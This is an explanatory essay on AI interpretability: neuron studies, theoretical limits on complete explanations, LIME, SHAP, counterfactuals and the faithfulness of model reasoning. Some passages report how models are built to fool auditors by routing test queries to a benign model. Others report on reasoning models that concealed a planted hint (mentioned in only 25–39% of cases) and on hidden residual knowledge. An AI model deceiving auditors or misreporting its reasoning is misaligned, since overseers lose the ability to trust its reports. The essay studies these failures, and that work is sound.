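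For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's *loss* rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the right word about 6% less probability than before. The researchers call the effect modest. But Bushnaq's warning also applies here, because the better a model already is, the more training it takes to undo a given rise in loss.

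They also worked out which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and sorted the firings into groups. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second group for tornadoes. The paper accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would have been a harder test, since few random passages have anything to do with either state.

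Another test was closer to what an engineer would need. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the neuron's output with values that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description alone, and this undid 73% of the damage that they considered restorable. It worked only where the neuron fired strongly, but strong firings also matter most to the model. An AI could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire harder than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A plausible but empty label would be unlikely to allow that, so these descriptions are better supported than most earlier labels were.

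Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron does to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each neuron that fires adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts alone, and an automatic description of those texts missed that it promotes the word.

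In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure covers one firing at a time, whereas Cammarata counts a neuron's functions across everything it does. A neuron could have ten unrelated functions and still perform only one each time it fires.

It is also unclear how far the Goodfire result depends on the kind of model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) tested two other mixture-of-experts models and found that the models' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

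### Tracing one answer

Suppose the discount office asks a chatbot about Marta and the answer is no. A trace would have to show which neurons contributed to that "no" and how each affected the next. Good descriptions of the neurons help, but they don't show which ones mattered. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers give the example of a model asked what colour a sapphire is. They found three features that all seemed related to blue, but only one affected the answer when they turned it down. They collected ten such groups, each with three to five similar-looking features.

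Finding out which one matters requires intervening on the network, and this works to some extent. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to it. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce also showed in November 2025 that a circuit of relatively few neurons can faithfully account for what a model does.

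The neurons needed for each token are few only relative to the size of the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models (those without experts), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

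Reading the descriptions of the roughly 286,000 neurons involved in a single token would take 33 days without sleep, at ten seconds each. An AI could read them faster, but somebody would have to trust its summary. The group also redid the count for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they had also kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. Including that expert, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking the neurons with a better method lowers the figure to 12%, which is still a small share but larger than the headline number suggests.

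The connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream instead. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a list of only 4,096 numbers per token, so many signals have to share the same space. Linsefors argues that superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while the information that passes between them remains mixed. Shone and Dunlap's results are more hopeful. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

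Even a perfect trace of how the model produced Marta's "no" would not give her a rule that she could hold the office to. The trace might show that a neuron for pensions fired and made "no" slightly less likely. It would show a limit of 18,000 euros only if the model had happened to compute one. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is quicker, but its answer is also generated text and may not match what the neurons did.

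### Predicting the whole model

A dictionary of neurons doesn't by itself let anyone predict what a model will do in new cases, for much the same reason that readable rules didn't make XCON easy to predict. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, form about 105 billion pairs. A July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread had already listed understanding a very large model as a whole as a separate problem from splitting it into understandable pieces. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues recovered was for the loss of one neuron. Replacing all the neurons with guesses from their descriptions would probably cause errors to build up from layer to layer.

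The sharpest replies to Cammarata were about this. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but it doesn't contradict the 90%, since a person can know most of the words in a book without following the plot. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

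Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, *Media Monitor* reports. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. His more detailed reasons come from the interview of the year before, so they are not a reply to the essay. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He considers models too complex and messy, and sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of one to give the robust guarantees that some people want. The studies of November 2026 make the mess look smaller than it did in 2025, but none of the results above comes near a guarantee.

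Partial knowledge of a model can still be useful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple scorer, much like the discount office's four numbers, that uses a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as a harmful request. Building one requires labelled examples but not an understanding of how the rest of the model works. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried single neurons for the same purpose. Without extra training, these detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

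Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that developers had deliberately hidden in a model by further training. Shone and Dunlap examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on a test of that knowledge, but with most of the methods studied, the knowledge still seemed to be there, so the test scores alone would have been misleading. The neurons helped to show how the training had hidden it. This is progress in checking for particular faults, although an auditor who finds one hidden behaviour doesn't know how many others there are.

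Showing that an explanation can predict a model's behavior would take a different kind of test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, since a theory has to be tested in new situations. The post suggests trying patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, strings of nonsense, and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt alone would. At the discount office, someone with the neuron descriptions would have to forecast which of next month's applicants the chatbot will refuse, and do it better than a clerk who has only read the forms.

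## Whether a short and complete explanation can exist

An explanation of the chatbot is complete if it lets someone predict every one of the chatbot's verdicts. The list of weights already does this in principle, but nobody can understand it by reading it. Better tools might find a shorter explanation. How much shorter depends partly on mathematics, because some behaviour has no short description for any tool to find.

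### The shortest program for a behaviour

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a behaviour is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but its complexity is tiny, because one line of code can print it. If the two million characters record coin tosses instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the text can print them.

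A system's complexity depends on its behaviour, not on how it is implemented. If a network with a billion weights gave the same verdict as the discount office's six rules on every possible form, its complexity would be that of the six rules, at most a few thousand bits. A model's size therefore sets an upper limit on its complexity, but its actual complexity may be far lower.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to the complexity, because a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program. The bigger drawback is that no procedure can compute the complexity of every behaviour, a limit closely related to Rice's theorem. Someone who finds a short program knows the complexity is no higher than the program's length, but can rarely prove that no shorter one exists.

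### Why a much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to argue that people cannot have a perfect explanation of a complex model. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system is a function, which gives an output for each input.
2. An explanation is another function that approximates the system and that people can understand.
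3. People can understand only functions whose complexity is below some limit.
4. If an explanation gives the right output for every input, any program for the explanation is also a program for the system. The system's complexity is then no higher than the explanation's.
5. So if the system's complexity is above the human limit, every explanation that people can understand is wrong for at least one input.

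Steps 4 and 5 follow almost directly from the definition of complexity. Step 3 is an assumption about people, and the argument also depends on real systems exceeding the limit.

Most possible functions have no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A function can output yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible functions. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 programs of 100 bits or fewer, which is just under 2^101, and each computes at most one function. So at most one function in 2^923 can be described by a program that short.

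Real tasks, however, are not random functions. If they were, no model could learn them from examples, because old cases would reveal nothing about new ones. "Yes if at least five of the ten answers are yes" is one of the rare functions with a short description, and useful tasks tend to have regularities of this kind. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much smaller if it only has to cover the cases that occur in real data. For a model with 1,000 inputs, a grid with ten steps along each input and one output per cell has 10^1000 cells. If the cases that occur all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, only about 10^10 cells matter, which is still too many for a person to read.

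It also matters how wrong the explanation is. For a random function it is very wrong. By Rao's method, the chance that any description of 100 bits or fewer gets three quarters of the 1,024 cases right is below 1 in 2^83. (Rao states the result for descriptions nearly as long as the full table of answers, but the proof covers only those up to about 18% of its length.)

For other functions, a short explanation can have negligible error. For example, a program might grant a discount to anyone who answers yes to at least 20 of 40 questions, but reverse that decision for a million forms picked at random. Listing the exceptions takes more than 20 million bits, so no complete explanation is short. But the one-sentence rule alone is wrong for fewer than one in a million of the 1.1 trillion possible forms.

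### From a complex task to a long explanation

Rao's argument starts from a model that is already complex. Perhaps a simple model could do the same work. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, close this gap by starting from the task. For an input x with the right answer y, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The terms have these meanings:

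- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, −log Q(y|x) is the model's *log-perplexity* in bits. It is 3 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, and 0 if the model is certain of it.
- e is a complete explanation of what the model does with the input x, and |e| is its length in characters.
- L is the largest number of bits that a character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text.
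- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the input.
- c is a constant that is the same for every model and every question.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that outputs the answer. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer and assign short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. The right answer gets a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code together are enough to reproduce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. The term with the 2 in front covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

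In an invented example that ignores the constant, the right answer has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 200,000 bits. The explanation has to supply the other 800,000 bits, which is roughly 114,000 characters at 7 bits per character.

A person could read the explanation in under two hours at the averages Suzuki and Wang use, 4.6 characters per word and 238 words per minute. The answer itself would be longer, at 143,000 characters or more. The inequality can never require the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. Marta's answer is a yes or a no, so the inequality sets no minimum length for its explanation.

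The limit on how short a complete explanation can be is useful only when applied to many cases together, such as a million forms as the input and a million verdicts as the output. In the discount office, six rules produce all million verdicts, so a short and complete explanation exists. A chatbot that answers a million questions on medicine, history and tax law may have no such explanation.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

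Suzuki and Wang conclude that no AI system can perform a complex task well and also have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Such an explanation is complete even if it doesn't follow the model's internal steps.

Any three of these are possible together. The discount office has a simple task, so it can have the other three. A useless model that gives every answer the same probability can be completely explained in one sentence, even if the task is complex. The weights of a good language model are a complete explanation that nobody can understand, and the model may also have understandable explanations that are incomplete. Suzuki and Wang think developers will rarely be able to change the task or accept worse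 performance, and that they therefore have to give up completeness.

The inequality sometimes allows a short explanation even when the answers are very complex. Suppose the right answer is a record of a million coin tosses, which has a complexity of about a million bits. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, so its log-perplexity is also a million bits. This accounts for all of the complexity, so one sentence can explain the model completely. The same is true whenever the answers are complex only because they are random.

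The explanation has to be long only if the answers contain details that are fixed but follow no pattern, like the numbers in a phone directory. Suzuki and Wang prove that such tasks exist, using one whose only right answer is a long string that no shorter program can produce. Everyday conversation seems to be a mixture, since the wording of a good answer is partly a matter of chance but the facts are not. Nobody can measure the mixture, and Suzuki and Wang concede that calculating the complexity of a real task is practically impossible. They hypothesize that no short program will ever write text well, because none did before large models arrived. This is plausible, since a model that can supply millions of facts must store them somewhere, but it is a judgement from experience, not part of the proof.

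### What length leaves out

Anyone with an open-weight model already has a complete explanation of it, so the theorems don't make any model impossible to explain. Suzuki and Wang accept this, but by their figures a person reading day and night would need 14 years to get through even a small model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

The theorems apply to rule-based code as well as to trained models. Their definition of an AI system covers every deterministic program, including XCON with its 2,500 rules. If those rules contained no repetition, no shorter account of XCON could be complete. Replacing a chatbot with handwritten rules wouldn't avoid the limit, because rules that answered equally well would have to satisfy the same inequality. Long rule-based programs must be easier to work with for some other reason, perhaps because their parts have names and known purposes.

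The weakest part of the argument is its use of length as a proxy for comprehension, because a short explanation can be useless. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules of the game and an instruction to try every continuation to the end and choose the best move. This explanation is complete, but no person or computer could use it to find a move in the middle of a game. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list among the limits of their work.

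Long explanations can also be usable. Suzuki and Wang hold that a very long explanation is never understandable, and that one which seems understandable because it is regular must have a short equivalent, as the repeated "01" does. A phone directory for a million households has no short equivalent, but anyone who knows the alphabet can find the number for any name in it, because they need only a small part at a time and know where to look. The weights of a network are not arranged this way, and a calculation may use a large share of them at once. This is a better reason to call a network opaque than its size in bits.

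### Explaining one decision

Marta needs only an explanation of her own case. This can be much shorter than an explanation covering every household in the country, and it never has to be longer, since the complete explanation would cover her case too.

Rao claims more than this for models whose output changes gradually. The scorer is one, because its score falls by 0.4 for every extra 1,000 euros of income. Couples with a pension and an income within 250 euros of Marta's therefore get scores within 0.1 of hers. "The score is about −0.1" is accurate enough for all of them, and an explanation like this stays short however complicated the model is elsewhere. But Marta learns from it only that people almost exactly like her get almost the same score.

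According to Rao, the explanation gets only slightly longer as the neighbourhood grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The proof doesn't support this, because it divides a large neighbourhood into small regions with one output each but doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs. With ten inputs and ten steps along each, there could be ten billion outputs. The result holds only for neighbourhoods so small that a single output is enough.

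A more useful kind of local explanation picks out the facts that settled the case. Under the six rules, a person who lives alone on 30,000 euros gets no discount, with or without a pension, because the limit would be at most 14,000 euros. Income and household size together are a *sufficient reason* for the refusal, meaning that no change in the other facts could alter it. (There are separate impossibility results for methods that instead score the importance of each input.) A sufficient reason can be both short and true, but it may be hard to find.

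### How hard it is to find an explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how much computing it takes to answer questions like these for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. The three are decision trees, which check one input at a time and use the result to choose the next; weighted sums, like the office's scorer; and neural networks. In the table, "easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method with this property, and most experts believe that none exists.

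| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only these facts are fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

None of the questions is easier to answer for the network than for the other two models, but each of the simpler models also has one hard question. For a weighted sum, it is hard to count the cases that get a yes, because that means counting all the combinations of weights that reach a threshold. A good approximation is easy for a weighted sum, though not for a network. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also easy for a weighted sum. A computer ranks the facts by how strongly they support the verdict,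 then adds them from the top until the rest could no longer overturn it. For a tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason is the hard question. A computer can quickly check any proposed reason, but it may have to try a vast number of them to find the smallest.

Barceló and colleagues also found signs that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under further technical assumptions, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

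Counting is just as hard for written rules that combine conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not". Such rules form a logical formula, and the proof that counting is hard for networks relies on the fact that a network can imitate any logical formula without becoming much larger. Questions about decision trees are easier to answer because the trees have a restricted form, whether a person wrote them or a computer trained them.

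All these results concern the worst case. With ten inputs, a computer can try all 1,024 sets of facts in an instant. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as definitive, since most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement.

A reason that holds without exception may have to include nearly every fact. Later researchers therefore allowed exceptions, so that a reason only has to settle the verdict with a probability of, say, 95%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that allowing exceptions makes reasons harder to find. Even for a decision tree, it is hard to find such a reason that contains no unnecessary facts.

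Surprisingly, Bassan and colleagues prove that a similar question about the whole model is easy to answer. The question is which inputs are enough to predict the model's verdict 95% of the time, on average over all applicants. For a network, the average has to be over a fixed set of cases, such as the office's old files. The method starts with all the inputs and keeps dropping the one that matters least, until dropping another would push the average below 95%.

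This works because an extra fact never makes the verdict harder to predict on average, though it can for one person. Suppose the office refuses a pensioner with a high income. Someone who knows only that she is a pensioner will think a refusal less likely than someone who knows nothing about her, but will change their mind on learning her income. A computer that drops her facts one at a time can therefore get stuck, even when dropping two at once would give a shorter reason.

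A reason for a single decision can therefore be harder to find than one for the whole model. In an unusual case it can also be longer, because the reason for the whole model only has to work on average. But a reason for the whole model gives rather little detail. An applicant might learn that income and household size predict 95% of the verdicts and still not know the income limit.

### Whether the claims about regulation follow

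Rao presents as a theorem the claim that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The earlier result guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input. Rao asserts without proof that the error stops being negligible as models become more complex. The program with 40 questions and a million exceptions is a counterexample, unless an error rate below one in a million is too high. That rate might be too high for a safety system that has to work every time, but hardly for a letter about an electricity bill.

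Rao also suggests that some existing laws may require the impossible, and gives Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as an example. By Rao's account, the article requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, because people can interpret one output without being able to predict every other one. The theorem would be a problem for a law that required a complete one-page explanation of a large language model.

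Rao concludes that regulators should specify how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will tolerate, with stricter limits where the risks are higher. This advice is sensible even without the theorem. An inspector can check the error by trying the explanation on a sample of cases. If the explanation fails, the inspector usually can't tell whether a better one of the same length exists, because that depends on complexities that nobody can compute.

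Suzuki and Wang want AI governance to assume that the faithfulness of explanations is always incomplete. That is reasonable for general-purpose chatbots but not for every system, since their inequality allows a complete explanation when the task is simple enough. A regulator could also require a complete explanation and accept a less accurate model. Suzuki and Wang treat this as an exceptional case, but mathematics can't settle how much accuracy to give up for a complete explanation. They also write as if incomplete explanations must be unfaithful, but a sentence stating the scorer's income limit for Marta's household is faithful even though it is incomplete.

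## Explanations produced after the decision

Even when nobody can explain a whole model, a second program can produce an account of one decision, called an *after-the-fact explanation* or "post-hoc" explanation. The three best-known methods run the model on many inputs and measure how its output changes, so they don't need the model's weights. Suppose the discount office has replaced its scorer with a large network, and Marta asks why it refused her.

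### A simple stand-in

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME. For Marta it would work like this:

1. Make a few thousand variants of her form by changing some of the entries.
2. Run the network on each variant and record the output.
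3. Give each variant an importance that shrinks with its distance from her real form.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded outputs, so that the errors are smallest where the importance is greatest.

The fourth step minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants z, where f(z) is the network's output, g(z) is the simple stand-in's output, and π(z) is the variant's importance. The stand-in's weights are the explanation. For example, if income has a large negative weight, a higher income would have counted against her.

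LIME's explanation depends on how much the variants may differ from the original case. The office's old rules grant the discount to every household of five or more. If LIME explains those rules using only households close to Marta's, the stand-in reflects the income limit. If it also uses larger households, the stand-in gives more weight to household size and less to income, although the program and Marta's form are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may not be faithful to the model if the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits and showing the user the result.

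### Sharing the credit

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For a model with M inputs, the credit of input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

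|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and f(S) is the output when the model has only those inputs. With two inputs, the fraction in front is always 1/2.

For example, two small models might look only at whether an applicant has a low income and whether she has a pension. One outputs 1, meaning yes, only if she has both, and the other outputs 1 if she has at least one.

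| Inputs present | Requires both | Requires either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Pension only | 0 | 1 |
| Low income and pension | 1 | 1 |

Both models grant the discount to an applicant with a low income and a pension. In the model that requires both, low income adds 0 if it is counted first and 1 if it is counted second. In the model that requires either, it adds 1 if counted first and 0 if counted second. Its credit averages 0.5 in each model, as does the pension's. Someone who sees only these credits can't tell which model made the decision, although an applicant who lost her pension would lose the discount under the first model and keep it under the second.

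This calculation treats a missing input as a "no". SHAP software usually fills in missing inputs with values from other cases and averages the results. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, each input gets 0.375 in the model that requires both and 0.125 in the other. The credits now differ between these two models, but this method will give other pairs of models identical credits. A reader also needs to know which method the software used.

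Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley's formula meets three conditions. The credits plus a starting value must add up to the output. A missing input must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, that input's credit must not fall. These are reasonable conditions for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that the credits will answer an applicant's question.

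For a weighted sum with independent inputs, an input's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose the average applicant to the office has an income of 15,000 euros and 2.5 household members, and 40% of applicants draw a pension. The scorer's average score is then 1.27. Marta's income contributes −0.8, her household size −0.75 and her pension +0.18, which brings her score to −0.1. She could learn from this that her income counted most against her, but not that she was 250 euros over the limit.

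### The smallest change that alters the result

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a person what would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. If the scorer had refused Marta, the office could tell her that she would have got the discount with an income of 16,700 euros.

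She would also have got it if a third person had lived in her household. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several such alternatives, because the person may not be able to make the smallest change. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argue that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

An organisation has some power when it can choose which explanation of a decision to give. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. The explanation is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that matters most for a complaint, which is that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

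### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different accounts of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets. One was a version of COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants and their risk of reoffending, with seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants, meaning that an input near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

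Agreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs, where both methods scored the same patches and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no rule.

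Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing, which they often aren't. The credits of 0.5 and 0.375 above are both correct because they use different definitions of a missing input. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to these definitions and to how methods treat inputs that work in combination, and looks for groups of cases where the methods agree. That may help an analyst, but an applicant who gets a single ranking in a letter can't tell what it measures.

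Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. For example, sex could be among the top three for one model but not for the other. Both explanations may be faithful, since the models work differently. But an organisation with several equally accurate models could choose the one whose explanations look best.

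### Models built to look fair

An organisation can also build a model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP feed a model artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases. The detector sent real cases to a model that decided purely by race or, in the credit data, by gender, and sent artificial cases to a model that used something harmless instead. Some Volkswagen diesel cars used similar software to run cleanly only during emissions tests.

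The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the model disguised against SHAP made the same decision as the discriminatory model. The model disguised against LIME made the same decision in every real case.

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decision, SHAP version |
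|---|---|---|---|
| US defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. It also multiplied the LIME and SHAP scores, and the combined score was harder to fool. However, the paper tested this score only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately. An attacker who knew about the combination could train a detector for it.

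This attack works on an auditor who can query the model but not inspect it. Anyone who read the program's code would find a detector that sends cases to two models. The real decisions also remain discriminatory, so an auditor with the office's files could find the discrimination by counting approvals by race. An audit for discrimination should therefore start with the actual decisions.

### What the credits leave open

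Explanations can also fail when nobody is cheating. A positive credit doesn't necessarily mean that more of an input would raise the score, though people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is *complete* if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function.

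For example, suppose a model's only input is income, Marta's output is 0.4 and the average output is 0.6. Completeness requires the credit for income to be −0.2, however the model treats other incomes. Earning slightly less could raise Marta's output in one such model and lower it in another, so she can't use the credit to work out whether earning slightly more or slightly less would raise her output.

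The proof extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways in which the output might react to a small change in one input, there are models that react in those two ways and give the input the same credit. Suppose that someone uses the credit to decide whether a model reacts in the first way or the second. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of correct answers when the second is true, and specificity is the share when the first is true, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no use of the credits is guaranteed to beat it. The models have to be flexible enough for the proof to work, but ordinary neural networks are.

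Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, because a result about the worst-case model may matter little in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the credits to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output depended on the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

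As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model with the input changed. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1% or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. Each randomly chosen value then has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, and five tries raise that to at least 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The number of tries needed grows quickly if several inputs have to change together. For ten inputs, they estimate roughly 20,000, which is still feasible for a fast model.

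*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that crediting single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated. Its partial remedy is to credit groups of inputs. In the model that requires a low income and a pension, for example, the two would share the credit as a group.

The newest theoretical work, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), also covers counterfactuals. It examines whether an explanation rules out any behaviour on other cases that the decision alone left open. SHAP rules out nothing more for decision trees of unlimited depth, but it does rule out some behaviour for trees with a known maximum depth.

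Counterfactuals follow the same pattern, unless they come with a guarantee. If Marta knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can infer from the figure of 16,700 euros that 16,600 would also have been low enough. If it could be any kind of model, it might have refused her at 16,600. If she had a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, she would know that every form closer to hers would also be refused. But the programs people use in practice search for a small change and can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

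Günther and colleagues show that no finite number of explanations solves the problem. They apply a strict standard, counting only what a person can conclude with certainty. Real networks may be regular enough that an explanation is usually a good guide, a question they leave to later research. Their results also cover only data in tables. Still, these methods are most reliable for simple models, where they are needed least. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models in the first place.

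### Language models that explain themselves

A chatbot can write its own explanation, but the reasons it gives after refusing Marta may not match how it reached the answer. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on things the text leaves out.

Experimenters test this by planting a hint. At the discount office, they could do it as follows:

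1. Ask the chatbot about several hundred applications and record the answers.
2. Ask again, with an added line saying that a supervisor expects a refusal.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes from yes to no, and repeat them to rule out chance.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases admits that the supervisor's opinion made a difference.

Suppose Marta's application is one of these cases and the reasoning mentions only her income. That explanation is plausible because her income is close to the limit, but it isn't faithful, because the chatbot granted the discount on the same income when there was no hint.

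In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this design on two reasoning models. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

Results also depend on what counts as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) requires the reasoning to show that the answer depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the hint but then claims the answer was checked independently counts as unfaithful. Three other AI models judge the reasoning from only its first 4,000 characters, so they would miss a later admission. A more lenient standard could give a much higher admission rate for the same texts.

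Even a model that always reported using hints might leave out other influences. The experimenters can check whether the reasoning mentions a hint because they planted the hint themselves. In an ordinary application, a foreign surname or an awkward phrase might affect the chatbot's answer, and nobody would know to check whether the reasoning mentioned it.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

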